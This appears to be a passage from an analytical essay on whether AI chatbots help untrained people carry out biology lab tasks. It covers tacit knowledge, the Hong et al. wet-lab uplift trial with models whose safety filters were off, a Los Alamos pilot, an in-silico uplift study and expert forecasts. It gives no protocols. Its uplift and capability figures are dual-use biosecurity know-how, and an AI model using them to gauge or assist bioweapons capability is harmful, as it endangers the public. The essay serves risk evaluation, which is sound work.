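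Trainees in that class averaged 17.75 out of 19 when they performed the procedure on a model, compared with 15.14 in the ordinary class, and they were also more confident. The two classes did not differ significantly on a test of what they knew about the procedure.

The surgeons who scored the trainees didn't know which class each had attended, but the comparison was still biased towards the new class. The researchers derived the scoring checklist from the same interviews as the lessons, so the new class had been taught much of what the checklist tested. The new class's instructor was also one of the surgeons they had interviewed, while the other instructor had not seen the material. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, identify a wider problem with such trials. Lessons based on cognitive task analysis consistently work better than experts' unaided explanations,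 but whoever turns the interviews into lessons also decides how to teach them. Students may therefore benefit from better-designed lessons as well as from the steps recovered in the interviews.

Researchers have also used the method in undergraduate science. A US grant for one double-blind study, listed in the Grantome database, gives the same explanation as the surgical research, that professors often unknowingly omit many of the steps needed to solve a problem. *Translating Expertise Into Effective Instruction* (Feldon, Timmer and colleagues, 2010) examined how such teaching affected the quality of biology students' laboratory reports and whether the students stayed on. Those outcomes have more to do with reasoning and persistence than with bench skill, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a beginner could do the physical work.

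The ordinary class in Campbell's trial may be the more informative one for estimates about novices. Its trainees got about 80 percent of the checklist right without the fuller list. They had watched a demonstration, practised and received corrections, and a learner can pick up a good deal this way that no teacher puts into words. The novice whom the virologist has to imagine works alone, so a step missing from the instructions is a bigger obstacle for that novice than for a student. The virologist has mostly seen students, and may never have noticed how many missing steps they picked up by watching her.

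### Skilled laboratories that got different results

Scientists also leave things out when they write for each other. Biologists who study ageing often use tiny worms of the genus *Caenorhabditis* and measure lifespan by checking at intervals how many have died. The method looks fairly simple but requires training, according to *Automated lifespan determination across Caenorhabditis strains and species reveals assay-specific effects*, and laboratories have failed to reproduce each other's results on ageing despite strenuous efforts to find out why. *Applying C. elegans to the Industrial Drug Discovery Process to Slow Aging* points to small differences in method that papers don't report, such as how a laboratory grows the worms' food.

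Three American laboratories dealt with the problem by agreeing on the details in advance. They wrote hundreds of pages of standard procedures, according to Patrick Phillips, who led the laboratory at the University of Oregon. *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds* reports that repeated trials under this strict coordination gave similar results in the three laboratories. A 2025 review of the programme, *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program*, reports that very little of the variation in survival came from differences between laboratories. About 15 percent arose within each laboratory, possibly from unidentified factors.

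The worm research partly supports both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. Skilled people had left habits that mattered out of their publications, but they could write down enough to get matching results once they had a reason to try. Matching another laboratory's results is also harder than keeping worms alive, which all of these laboratories could do and which may be all a beginner needs.

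Some skills are hard to describe, even for people trying hard to copy them. *Restricted science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) draws on interviews with scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute who had transplanted a whole genome from one bacterium to another. The work required handling liquid very gently. One scientist sat beside the team's expert, used the same materials and thought he was doing exactly what she did, but he got 20 successful transplants to her 2,000.

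The two professionals' results differed a hundredfold, and neither could say why. But the less successful one still had 20 successes. If the task had required only one, both would have passed, and an observer who recorded only passes and failures would have seen no difference in skill. An expert who remembers how much better the best people are can easily underestimate how many others would do well enough.

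Computational work can also depend on unwritten knowledge. *Quantifying Reproducibility in Computational Biology* describes several months of work to repeat a published computer analysis. It concludes that novices could reproduce only a few of the steps and only experts in the field could reproduce all of them. The researchers based this on estimates of how long each step would take different kinds of user, so the conclusion about novices is itself partly an expert judgment of difficulty.

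### The case that know-how passes through people

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that science relies on learned practices and traditions as well as explicit methods, as Stephen Turner (2026) recounts in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*. Scholars such as Harry Collins, Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley hold that this tacit knowledge passes mainly from person to person, and that people who assess risks routinely underestimate it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that it resides in individuals, in teams whose members each hold only part of it, and in an organisation's work habits. People pass it on by working side by side for long periods, often without noticing that they are teaching or learning.

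If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, AI helps novices less than it seems to, because it gives them only more text. They can't tell whether the instructions are correct, and even correct ones need adapting to their equipment and surroundings. Her main evidence is historical. A Soviet weapons plant received extensive written instructions from the institute that had designed the product, but the plant took five years to produce it. The plant's staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them.

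Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye also criticise the choice of experts. When a US advisory board considered whether others could misuse disputed influenza research, it interviewed the lead scientists and various influenza specialists, but not the people who had done the laboratory work. Important details about the work's difficulty came out only after the board made its recommendation. This fits the evidence from psychology. If, with practice, even the people doing the work stop noticing its difficulties, a senior scientist who only supervised it has little chance of seeing them.

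Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology with plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone else. Olvera says students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to learn to transfer small volumes of liquid properly. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that this was a slight exaggeration and that basic coordination is enough for most purposes. Even if Olvera is right, 50 attempts at a movement that takes a few seconds is not much practice, provided the beginner can tell which attempts went wrong. A mentor would point out the mistakes immediately, but a beginner working alone might not discover them for weeks.

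### The case that experts overstate the barrier

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they presume that misuse requires tacit knowledge. They propose that assessors instead break tacit knowledge down into separate abilities, each of which an AI model might be able to guide someone through in words.

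Brent and McKelvey's main case is a Norwegian ultranationalist with no real scientific training who taught himself enough chemistry from the internet to build a bomb. His notes show that, besides following instructions, he had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly solve unexpected problems. He is therefore a useful counterexample to the view that people can learn such judgment only from a mentor. Brent and McKelvey also assert that his work was more complex than the basic laboratory techniques of virology. But the complexity an expert sees in a task is not the same as its difficulty for a beginner. Nathan and Koedinger's mathematics teachers, for example, ranked equations as easier than story problems, but students found the equations harder.

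Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and concluded that the models gave accurate guidance. This finding doesn't show whether a novice could use that guidance.

Jia and colleagues make a narrower claim. They accept that the slowest skills in their ranking, such as diagnosing undocumented failures, are a real barrier and often require access to mentors. But they argue that basic skills are less of a barrier, partly because training material is widely available and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. They also mention the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022, and teenagers who have done experiments at home.

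The point about error is the most useful of these for anyone making an estimate. In the soufflé example, forgetting five steps made such a difference to the chef's estimate because one mistake ruined everything. If a procedure still works despite most mistakes, an expert can forget many steps and still predict the success rate fairly well. An experienced scientist may also know better than anyone whether a procedure works despite mistakes, since she has probably made most of them herself.

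### One term for several things

The two sides disagree partly because they define tacit knowledge differently. For Brent and McKelvey, knowledge stops being tacit once someone can put it into words, so anything AI manages to explain isn't tacit. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to analysts who reduce tacit knowledge to tips that somebody could write down, and by her definition AI can't supply much of it. Neither definition helps a forecaster estimate what share of novices would fail.

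AI companies use the term more loosely still. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, with questions that should be obscure to anyone who doesn't work in the field or hasn't tried the procedure. All the models scored above 63 percent, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 percent. However, someone has already put the answers to a multiple-choice test into words, so the test measures rare rather than tacit knowledge. A high score is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone correct their hand movements during a procedure.

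Cognitive task analysis gives a rough idea of how much unstated knowledge experts could put into words if asked properly. In the airway study, surgeons described 44 percent of the list without prompting and 66 percent with it, so they could state a good part of what they had first left out. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on their analysis of colonoscopy, and trained interviewers typically need 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise. The time required may explain why so much knowledge that people could write down stays unwritten. Even a full description has limits, because a beginner who reads "push gently" still has to find out how gently to push.

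### Cases with known endings

Writers on both sides of the dispute mostly chose cases whose outcomes they already knew. Readers in Fischhoff's study judged an outcome more likely when they had been told it happened. People who read about a failed weapons programme or a successful bomber also know the outcome, so they are open to the same bias.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples are large state programmes and research at the limit of what anyone could do. They are good evidence that written instructions aren't enough for work of that kind, which required many people and several sites to cooperate over years. They are much weaker evidence about a beginner who repeats an established procedure on a small scale. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley might reply that a real threat would involve the whole chain of work. That is a fair point about risk, but the virologist has to estimate the success rate for a single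 procedure.

Olvera's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a team of specialists. Its attempt at a biological attack harmed nobody. The reader who disagreed with Olvera called the failure "freakish incompetence". One failure isn't enough to tell whether the cult lacked know-how that nearly everyone would lack or was badly run.

Brent and McKelvey have the opposite problem, because they chose a man who succeeded and rely heavily on his own account of how he did it. People who try and give up rarely publish their notes, and they are missing from the evidence here, as they are with the iGEM students.

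Scientific papers also leave out failures. At the Venter Institute, attempts at the transplant routinely failed for two years, and the scientist responsible considered abandoning the project. The published article covers the difficulty in two sentences. Anyone who judges such work by reading papers will therefore underestimate its difficulty. Histories of secret programmes may make the work seem harder than it is, because they wouldn't include a small effort that went smoothly and stayed secret.

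### Whether a novice needs the expert's years

Experts sometimes infer from their own careers that a novice would also need years, which may overestimate the time required. People who develop a method spend much of their time finding out what works, and those who come later can use what they found. The Venter team, for example, spent its two years trying different ways to do something nobody had done before. Many experts also trained to get reliable results, whereas a novice in a trial may need to succeed only once.

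Starting from a method that has already worked doesn't always save much time, however. Six years after publishing its method, the Venter team could not make it work with another organism. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye also cite Vogel's account of a researcher who spent six years in a New York laboratory and then failed to repeat his own work in his home laboratory in Belgium. He had years of practice, so he was presumably missing something specific to the New York laboratory. His case supports the claim that know-how is local, but it weakens the idea that experts succeed because of their years of practice.

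Some skills could take an unsupervised novice even longer to learn than they took the expert. She had people around her who noticed her mistakes, and Jia and colleagues themselves expect manual techniques to take longer to learn without supervision.

Both sides agree that some kinds of judgment take years to acquire, but they disagree about how often a novice would need them. The answer depends on the task, so a general argument about tacit knowledge can't settle the dispute. Even specialists find it hard to predict which tasks will require such judgment. Romero-Severson and colleagues started from the premise that skill rather than knowledge is often the main barrier for untrained people in biology, yet most of their volunteers managed the task with some help. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices did better than expected at cell culture.

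Automation may also change which skills the user needs. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) lists several 2026 RAND studies of AI agents that use biological tools themselves. It also describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and run the instruments. The person making the request needs much less know-how than before, but people built the laboratory, prepared its materials, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. An expert estimating how well a novice would do with such a system has to decide whether to assume that the novice also has staff to do this work.

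## Trials that measure what novices can do

To find out how often novices fail at a task, researchers have to let some of them try it. Hong and colleagues did this with 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The few earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants.

### Eight weeks with hardly any instructions

Participants came to the laboratory for 39 sessions of four hours each. After safety training and a four-hour general introduction to using AI, they worked alone. The organisers told them what to produce but gave them no method. The laboratory had everything they needed, but they had to work out how to use the equipment and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

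The trial had five tasks. The first was a test of transferring small amounts of liquid accurately (pipetting). The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and making a harmless virus that can't copy itself (virus production). The fifth was measuring how much of a particular RNA molecule a sample contained.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters turned off. Nobody could get help from another person. The organisers blocked email and messaging, and participants could read online forums but not post on them. Two coordinators collected the finished samples and mixed the two groups' work together, so the scientists who assessed it didn't know who had used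 AI.

### How many succeeded

| Task | Internet only (%) | Internet and AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78 | 82 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55 | 69 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18 | 16 |
| Virus production (core) | 12 | 18 |
| RNA measurement | 7 | 10 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks, so the effect of AI remains very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

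The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture. If AI made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would turn up about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (80 percent with AI against 63 percent without) and statistically significant. Looking only at people with good attendance can mislead if AI affects who keeps coming, but the 128 were split evenly between the two groups. A more serious weakness is that Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that one would come close to the cutoff by chance.

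After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes with some confidence that AI didn't have a large effect, and sees signs of a modest one.

### What a single pass rate hides

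In the internet group, 6.6 percent of people completed all three core tasks, but multiplying the group's success rates for the three tasks gives only about 1 percent. One reason for the gap is that people who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at the others. Of the nine who succeeded at virus production, five also succeeded at cloning, compared with 14 of all 76 people in the group. An expert who treats the stages as independent will therefore underestimate how many people finish. This partly offsets the overestimate that comes from forgetting some of the steps, as the chef in the previous section did.

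The other reason is that participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. The success rate for virus production therefore already includes the difficulty of cell culture, and multiplying the rates counts it twice. The same rule makes virus production look harder than it was for those who got to try it. In the internet group, nine of the 42 people who succeeded at cell culture went on to produce the virus, which is 21 percent, compared with 12 percent of the whole group.

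Many participants also had little time left. Half of the internet group had succeeded at cell culture by day 45 of a trial that lasted about 57 days, while the AI group reached that point on day 31. The RNA task became available only in session 23, so its low pass rate may be due as much to limited time as to difficulty. When deadlines are this tight, an expert who misjudges how fast beginners learn will also misjudge how many succeed.

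How well novices seemed to pipette depended heavily on when they were measured. At first, so few met the standard that on the second day the organisers let participants move on with twice the permitted error. Anyone who still fell short by day ten could also move on. Yet about 80 percent eventually met the full standard, and half of each group did so within about three days. Someone who watched only the first day could easily have underestimated how quickly people would improve, the same mistake Billeter's learners made.

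The pipetting result also bears on the dispute over tacit knowledge. Even Jia and colleagues expected an unsupervised beginner to need weeks to learn manual techniques, but most participants learned pipetting in days. Olvera's claim that students can need more than 50 attempts is fairly consistent with the result if each sample counts as an attempt. The median participant needed eight attempts without AI and five with it, and each attempt involved preparing 15 samples, for totals of 120 and 75 samples.

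Someone with a 20 percent chance of success on each try has a 36 percent chance of succeeding at least once in two tries and an 83 percent chance in eight, even without improving. In cloning and virus production, the median number of attempts was only two. A scientist who knows how often a procedure fails on a given day must therefore also guess how many days a novice will have, and how many the novice will use, to predict whether the novice will succeed. In the trial, 25 people left early or missed more than four sessions, and only four of them succeeded at cell culture. Participants were paid by the hour, with a bonus for staying to the end, so unpaid participants might have given up more often.

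Pass rates also depend on where the assessors set the standard. After the trial, but before they knew which group was which, Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for virus production to a fifth of its original level. The supplied materials had limited what anyone could achieve, and the new level matched what their own staff managed. An intermediate milestone, based on a different measurement, was harder to reach than the final test was to pass. In the AI group, 14 people passed the final test but only ten reached the milestone.

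Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on every step except the final step of cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.) This is good evidence that AI helped people get started and get further, but it is weaker than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier steps of that task, so a lead gained at the start shows up again at each later step.

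### Wrong advice in the transcripts

Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed notebooks and AI conversations for SecureBio and RAND, and corrected the count of people who had used the right materials for cloning. Their figures account for all 77 people in the AI group.

| What happened in molecular cloning | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials in their last attempt | 27 |
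| Used the right materials with the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 ended up with a plan that couldn't have worked, however skilled their lab work. They had to choose the plan on a computer, where AI should have been most useful, but the models often gave wrong advice.

Better advice would have had a limited effect. If the 31 people without a workable plan had had one, and had then succeeded at the same rate as those who did (41 percent), about 13 more would have completed the task. That would have raised the AI group's success rate from 16 to 32 percent. This estimate may be too high, since people who can spot a bad plan may also be better at bench work. But it leaves out any help that a better model could give with the bench work itself, or to the 17 people who never requested materials.

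The models' mistakes do more to explain why AI didn't help with cloning than why cloning was hard, since the internet group succeeded about as rarely without AI. Hong and colleagues found that AI users requested their first materials sooner, but that the two groups requested the correct ones at similar rates, which suggests that the models of mid-2025 sped up this choice without improving it.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and therefore expect that future trials could find more uplift. The size of the increase depends on how many people would still fail at the lab work after getting good advice.

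### What participants thought of the AI

In the second and eighth weeks, the organisers asked the AI group how much the AI was helping them and asked the internet group how much it would have helped. Between the two surveys, the AI group's estimates fell and the internet group's rose. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI group doesn't seem to have lost confidence in the AI because they were having a harder time than the internet group.

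Much like expert forecasters, the non-users knew from experience how hard the work was but had to imagine what help a chatbot would give. Someone who has been stuck for a week can more easily imagine a chatbot that would have given the right answer than one that confidently recommends the wrong materials.

The users' opinions weren't a reliable measure either. They lost confidence in the AI even though their group reached the halfway mark in cell culture two weeks sooner, a difference no individual participant could have noticed. People who used the AI more weren't clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. That doesn't prove the AI was useless, because people may ask more questions when they are stuck.

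Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey skills such as sterile technique better than text does. This would fit the surgical research in the previous section, where watching taught trainees much that their teachers hadn't put into words. The ratings also suggest that a novice with only the internet doesn't work just from written instructions. Scientists who trained before such videos were common may underestimate how much a beginner can now learn from them.

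### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

The pilot study by Romero-Severson and colleagues, published in December 2025, gave five volunteers internet access and another five internet access plus OpenAI's o1 model. Their task was to get bacteria to make a particular harmless protein. It took three days, and each person could try twice.

One of the five internet users completed all three days at the first attempt, compared with three of the five AI users. After the second attempt, the totals were three and four. The researchers found the protein in samples from two internet users and three AI users. AI therefore appears to triple the success rate based on first attempts, raise it by a third based on the totals after two attempts, or raise it by half based on the protein tests. In the last two cases, the groups differ by only one person.

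These results are too few to give a useful estimate of uplift, but they show that someone can complete every stage without making the product. One person in each group passed all three days and had no detectable protein at the end. A novice working alone, without a laboratory to test for the protein, would probably have thought the procedure had worked.

The researchers also observed problems in how the volunteers and the AI worked together. In earlier trial runs, a version of the AI that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Volunteers found its voice and video distracting and went back to text. An expert who judges an AI by the scientific quality of its answers would probably not predict either problem.

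The success rates were much higher than for cloning in the larger trial, although the volunteers had only a few days. Both the task and the set-up were different. The Los Alamos researchers provided exactly the materials the task required and offered help to anyone who got stuck, while Hong and colleagues' participants had to choose from a list and got no help. Such arrangements may matter as much as the biology when an expert estimates how many novices would succeed.

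### Novices at a computer

AI made a much bigger difference in a study that involved no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems on a computer, some with several AI models and some with only the internet. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, switching between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one long coding task.

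Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to just over 17 percent with it, or roughly three and a half times. The study's headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of success rates. The effect is still large, and the statistical evidence for it is much stronger than for anything in the laboratory trials.

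The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, the novices scored 5 percent without AI and 28 percent with it, while experts scored 22 percent. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The comparison shows that a novice with AI can give better answers than a hurried expert without it, but this doesn't mean the novice knows as much or could do the expert's job.

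On most of the tests, an AI model working alone did better than novices who were using AI. On one set of molecular biology questions, the AI alone scored 49 percent, while novices with AI scored 25 percent. Novices who deferred more to the AI tended to do better, so part of their difficulty was knowing when to trust it. An expert who estimated uplift from the model's own test scores would have overestimated it even in this study, which involved no lab work.

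One task showed no benefit from AI, with people scoring 58 percent without it and 53 percent with it. The organisers had given everyone the scientific paper on which the problem was based, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed the hardest part, which was finding the paper. The result is uncertain because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions, but the explanation is plausible. If AI helps mainly by finding the right source, uplift depends on how hard that source is to find without AI.

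### Why the two settings gave different answers

A computer task ends with an answer, so a participant can paste the question into the AI, submit its reply and get full marks if the reply is right. In the laboratory, the participant still has to follow the AI's advice, notice whether it worked and decide what to do next.

The computer tasks also came with a question written by an expert, whereas Hong and colleagues' participants had to work out what to ask and which details to include. This could explain why people with AI did so badly at choosing materials for cloning, even though that part also took place on a computer.

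The scoring also differed. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each question, so even a person who got one in six right contributed to the average. In the laboratory, a participant who got nearly everything right could still fail the task. If AI improves performance on most steps but one remains weak, the average score per step can rise a lot while few more people finish the task. Hong and colleagues found a mild version of this pattern in cloning, where the AI group was ahead at every step except the last.

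AI could therefore help the same person a great deal with tasks on a computer but little with laboratory work, so neither kind of study can replace the other. The laboratory trial more closely matches what the virologist is estimating. The computer study is more useful for estimating how well a novice could plan the work, which is only part of completing it.

### What the figures can calibrate

According to METR (2026), how much novices can do in a laboratory had been a major point of disagreement, and the trial helped to establish a baseline. That baseline is imprecise, because with five successes among 76 people, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of completing all three core tasks runs from about 3 to 14 percent. The trial is strong evidence against an estimate that half of novices would finish, but it is too small to show whether an estimate of 4 percent was more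 accurate than one of 12 percent.

The rates for individual tasks are more useful because they vary enough, from 7 to 78 percent without AI, to test whether experts can tell hard tasks from easy ones. The complications about order and timing described above apply to these rates, so an expert would need to know the trial's rules to make a fair prediction.

The rates also apply to a particular kind of novice. Of the participants, 81 percent were undergraduates, and half were studying biological subjects. The 127 who took a nonverbal reasoning test at the end of the trial averaged about 115, compared with 100 in the general population. A score 15 points higher was associated with nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Previous experience in biology made no measurable difference, though no participant had much. Experts adjusting the baseline for a different group should perhaps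 give more weight to how well its members solve unfamiliar problems than to whether they have taken a biology course.

The trial's eight weeks included only 156 hours over 39 sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work, and participants weren't allowed to study at home. Some who ran out of time would probably have succeeded with a few more weeks. Participants also couldn't ask anyone for help, as most people with an internet connection can. Both restrictions make the trial's baseline lower than it would be for a determined person with fewer limits.

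Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real project would be. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy equipment or obtain materials, and safety officers watched over them. They never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues also simplified some of the work, particularly cloning. They warn against concluding from their results that a novice could set up a working laboratory or carry out a whole project alone. METR says it doesn't know whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate what happens in the real world.

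The AI group mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in about the last two weeks of the trial. Today's models are much more capable, so the AI group's figures are now mainly of historical interest. What people can do in eight weeks without AI should change more slowly. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described wet-lab trials with more advanced models as something for the future, so for now an expert can check her estimate of the baseline against data but has to guess how novices would do with current AI.

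METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. Most of the costs are fixed, and once researchers have recruited the participants, giving them another AI model to use is fairly simple.

### Whether novices are the right people to study

Some critics think these trials test the wrong people. Trained scientists know what to ask an AI and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from better models before novices do. Some of the people behind past biological attacks also had advanced scientific training. The critics argue that if governments and companies wait until complete beginners succeed, they will have missed the point at which AI became dangerous when used by more skilled people.

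The main reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose there are a thousand novices for every trained biologist, the same tiny share of each group wants to cause harm, and a biologist is a hundred times as likely to succeed. Novices would still account for ten successes for every one by a biologist. But if a biologist is ten thousand times as likely to succeed, the proportions reverse. Which group matters more therefore depends partly on how often novices succeed, which the trials set out to measure.

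The critics have a stronger argument about timing. A trial in which novices gain little from AI doesn't rule out a large gain for a biology graduate who is missing one particular skill. METR agrees that researchers should start trying out ways to study experts, but expects trials with experts to be much harder. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is new research instead of an established procedure. Experts also differ widely in what they can already do. Researchers could account for this by having each scientist do one task with AI and a similar task without it, then comparing the results.

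Even if researchers studied experts, governments and companies would still have to estimate how much AI changes what untrained people can do. Studying experts might also introduce a new error. A virologist can use her own experience with AI to predict how much it would help another virologist, but if it has saved her weeks of work, she may expect it to do the same for a beginner who can't tell when it is wrong.

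## Expert forecasts scored against a trial

Seventy-seven people forecast what share of novices would complete all three core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues. They recorded their answers before anyone knew the result, so the hindsight bias Fischhoff studied couldn't distort them. METR considers these predictions a very useful reference point and reports that the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters.

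### Forecasts and result

Parry and colleagues report each group's median, the middle answer when all the answers stand in order.

| | Internet only (%) | Internet and AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8 | 16 |
| Virologists (17) | 30 | 40 |
| All forecasters (77) | 12 | 27 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All the medians were too high, some only slightly. Five people in the internet group succeeded, whereas a forecast of 8% corresponds to six people and a forecast of 30% to 23.

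Some of these misses could be due to chance. A standard formula for the 95 percent interval around a success rate, which works reasonably well even when successes are rare, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96. The interval is about 3 to 14 percent for the internet group (5 of 76) and about 2 to 13 percent for the AI group (4 of 77).

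The superforecasters' estimate for novices without AI falls inside the interval, so it is consistent with the trial. The virologists' estimate is about twice the interval's upper limit. With AI, every group's forecast was too high, including the superforecasters'. If the true rate had been 16 percent, a group of 77 would have produced four or fewer successes less than once in 200 trials.

### Errors about novices and errors about AI

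A forecast for novices with AI can be wrong because the forecaster misjudges the novices or misjudges how much AI helps them. The virologists' forecast for novices with AI was 34.8 percentage points too high. Their forecast for novices without AI was already 23.4 points too high. The remaining 11.4 points came from expecting AI to add 10 points, when the AI group finished 1.4 points behind the group without AI.

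| | Error about novices (points) | Error about AI's effect (points) | Total error in AI forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.4 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| Virologists | 23.4 | 11.4 | 34.8 |
| All forecasters | 5.4 | 16.4 | 21.8 |

The virologists' errors came mostly from misjudging how well novices would do on their own. The superforecasters were wrong almost only about the effect of AI. Both groups overestimated, by about the same amount, how much the models of mid-2025 would help, so knowing virology made little difference to that part of the forecast.

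The comparison changes if uplift is measured as a ratio. The virologists' median forecasts imply that AI would multiply success by 1.3 (40 divided by 30), compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole sample. The raw ratio in the trial was 0.79, but the five-task statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted gives 1.32 for the three core tasks together. The virologists, whose forecasts were the worst, therefore came closest to the trial's best estimate of the ratio.

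This is limited evidence, because the model's plausible range, 0.69 to 2.35, includes all three implied ratios. A high baseline also leaves less room for a large ratio, since a 30 percent chance of success can't quadruple. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, don't have that ceiling. The virologists still expected the smallest effect when measured in odds (a ratio of about 1.6, against 2.2 for the superforecasters), so the ceiling doesn't fully explain their lower ratio.

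A more basic problem is that a ratio of medians is not a median ratio. Suppose three virologists gave these forecasts:

| | Without AI (%) | With AI (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Second | 30 | 90 | 3 |
| Third | 35 | 35 | 1 |
| Median | 30 | 40 | 3 |

The medians of the first two columns exactly match those of the real virologists and give a ratio of 1.3, but the typical member of this trio expects AI to triple success. The differences in the earlier table can mislead in the same way. We would need the individual answers to know how much uplift the typical virologist expected.

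The trial contradicts the forecasts if the effect of AI is measured as a difference in success rates, but not if it is measured as a ratio. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the AI group. The forecasters' medians imply gains of 8 to 15 points, all outside that interval. The interval for the ratio extends up to 2.62, and the same forecasts expressed as ratios all fall inside it. Because the baseline is near 7 percent, AI could double the success rate by adding only about 7 points. The trial is therefore good evidence against a gain of 15 points, but only weak evidence against a doubling.

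If the virologists did expect a small ratio, they may have understood that a chatbot can't do the bench work. Or they may have thought that novices would manage well enough with YouTube and a search engine, leaving little for AI to add. In that case, their most accurate forecast, the ratio, would have resulted from their least accurate one, how well novices would do without AI.

### What 30 percent implies for each task

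The share of participants who complete all three tasks can't exceed the share who complete the hardest one. In the internet group, 12 percent succeeded at virus production, so at most 12 percent could have completed all three. The rate would have reached 12 percent only if everyone who produced the virus had also succeeded at cloning.

A virologist who predicts that 30 percent of novices will complete all three tasks must also expect at least 30 percent to complete each one. The actual success rates for cloning and virus production were 18 and 12 percent, and even the upper ends of their 95 percent intervals, about 29 and 21 percent, are below 30. Expecting exactly 30 percent on each task would fit her forecast only if the same people succeeded at all three. If success at one task were unrelated to success at another, she would have to expect about 67 percent on each, since 0.67 × 0.67 ×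 0.67 is about 0.30.

The virologist may really believe that the tasks are that easy, or she may have judged each task well without working out what her answer implied. The internet group's actual completion rates for the three tasks average 28.5 percent. A virologist who knew those rates, but answered with the rate for a typical task instead of the rate for completing all three, would have given almost exactly the virologists' median forecast.

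To correct her forecast, the virologist who thinks the tasks are easy needs to see how novices do, while the one who gave a typical rate only needs to do some arithmetic. A virologist's forecasts for the separate tasks would show which mistake she made, but Parry and colleagues concentrate on the combined result.

### The organisers' own forecast

The organisers also made forecasts, and the size of their trial depended on them. Hong and colleagues based their assumed overall success rates on a separate assumption for each core task, which they made after consulting experts and running pilots.

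| Task | Internet only, assumed (%) | Internet only, actual (%) | With AI, assumed (%) | With AI, actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53 | 55 | 58 | 69 |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5 | 18 | 85.5 | 16 |
| Virus production | 42 | 12 | 63 | 18 |
| All three | 18.8 | 6.6 | 40.4 | 5.2 |

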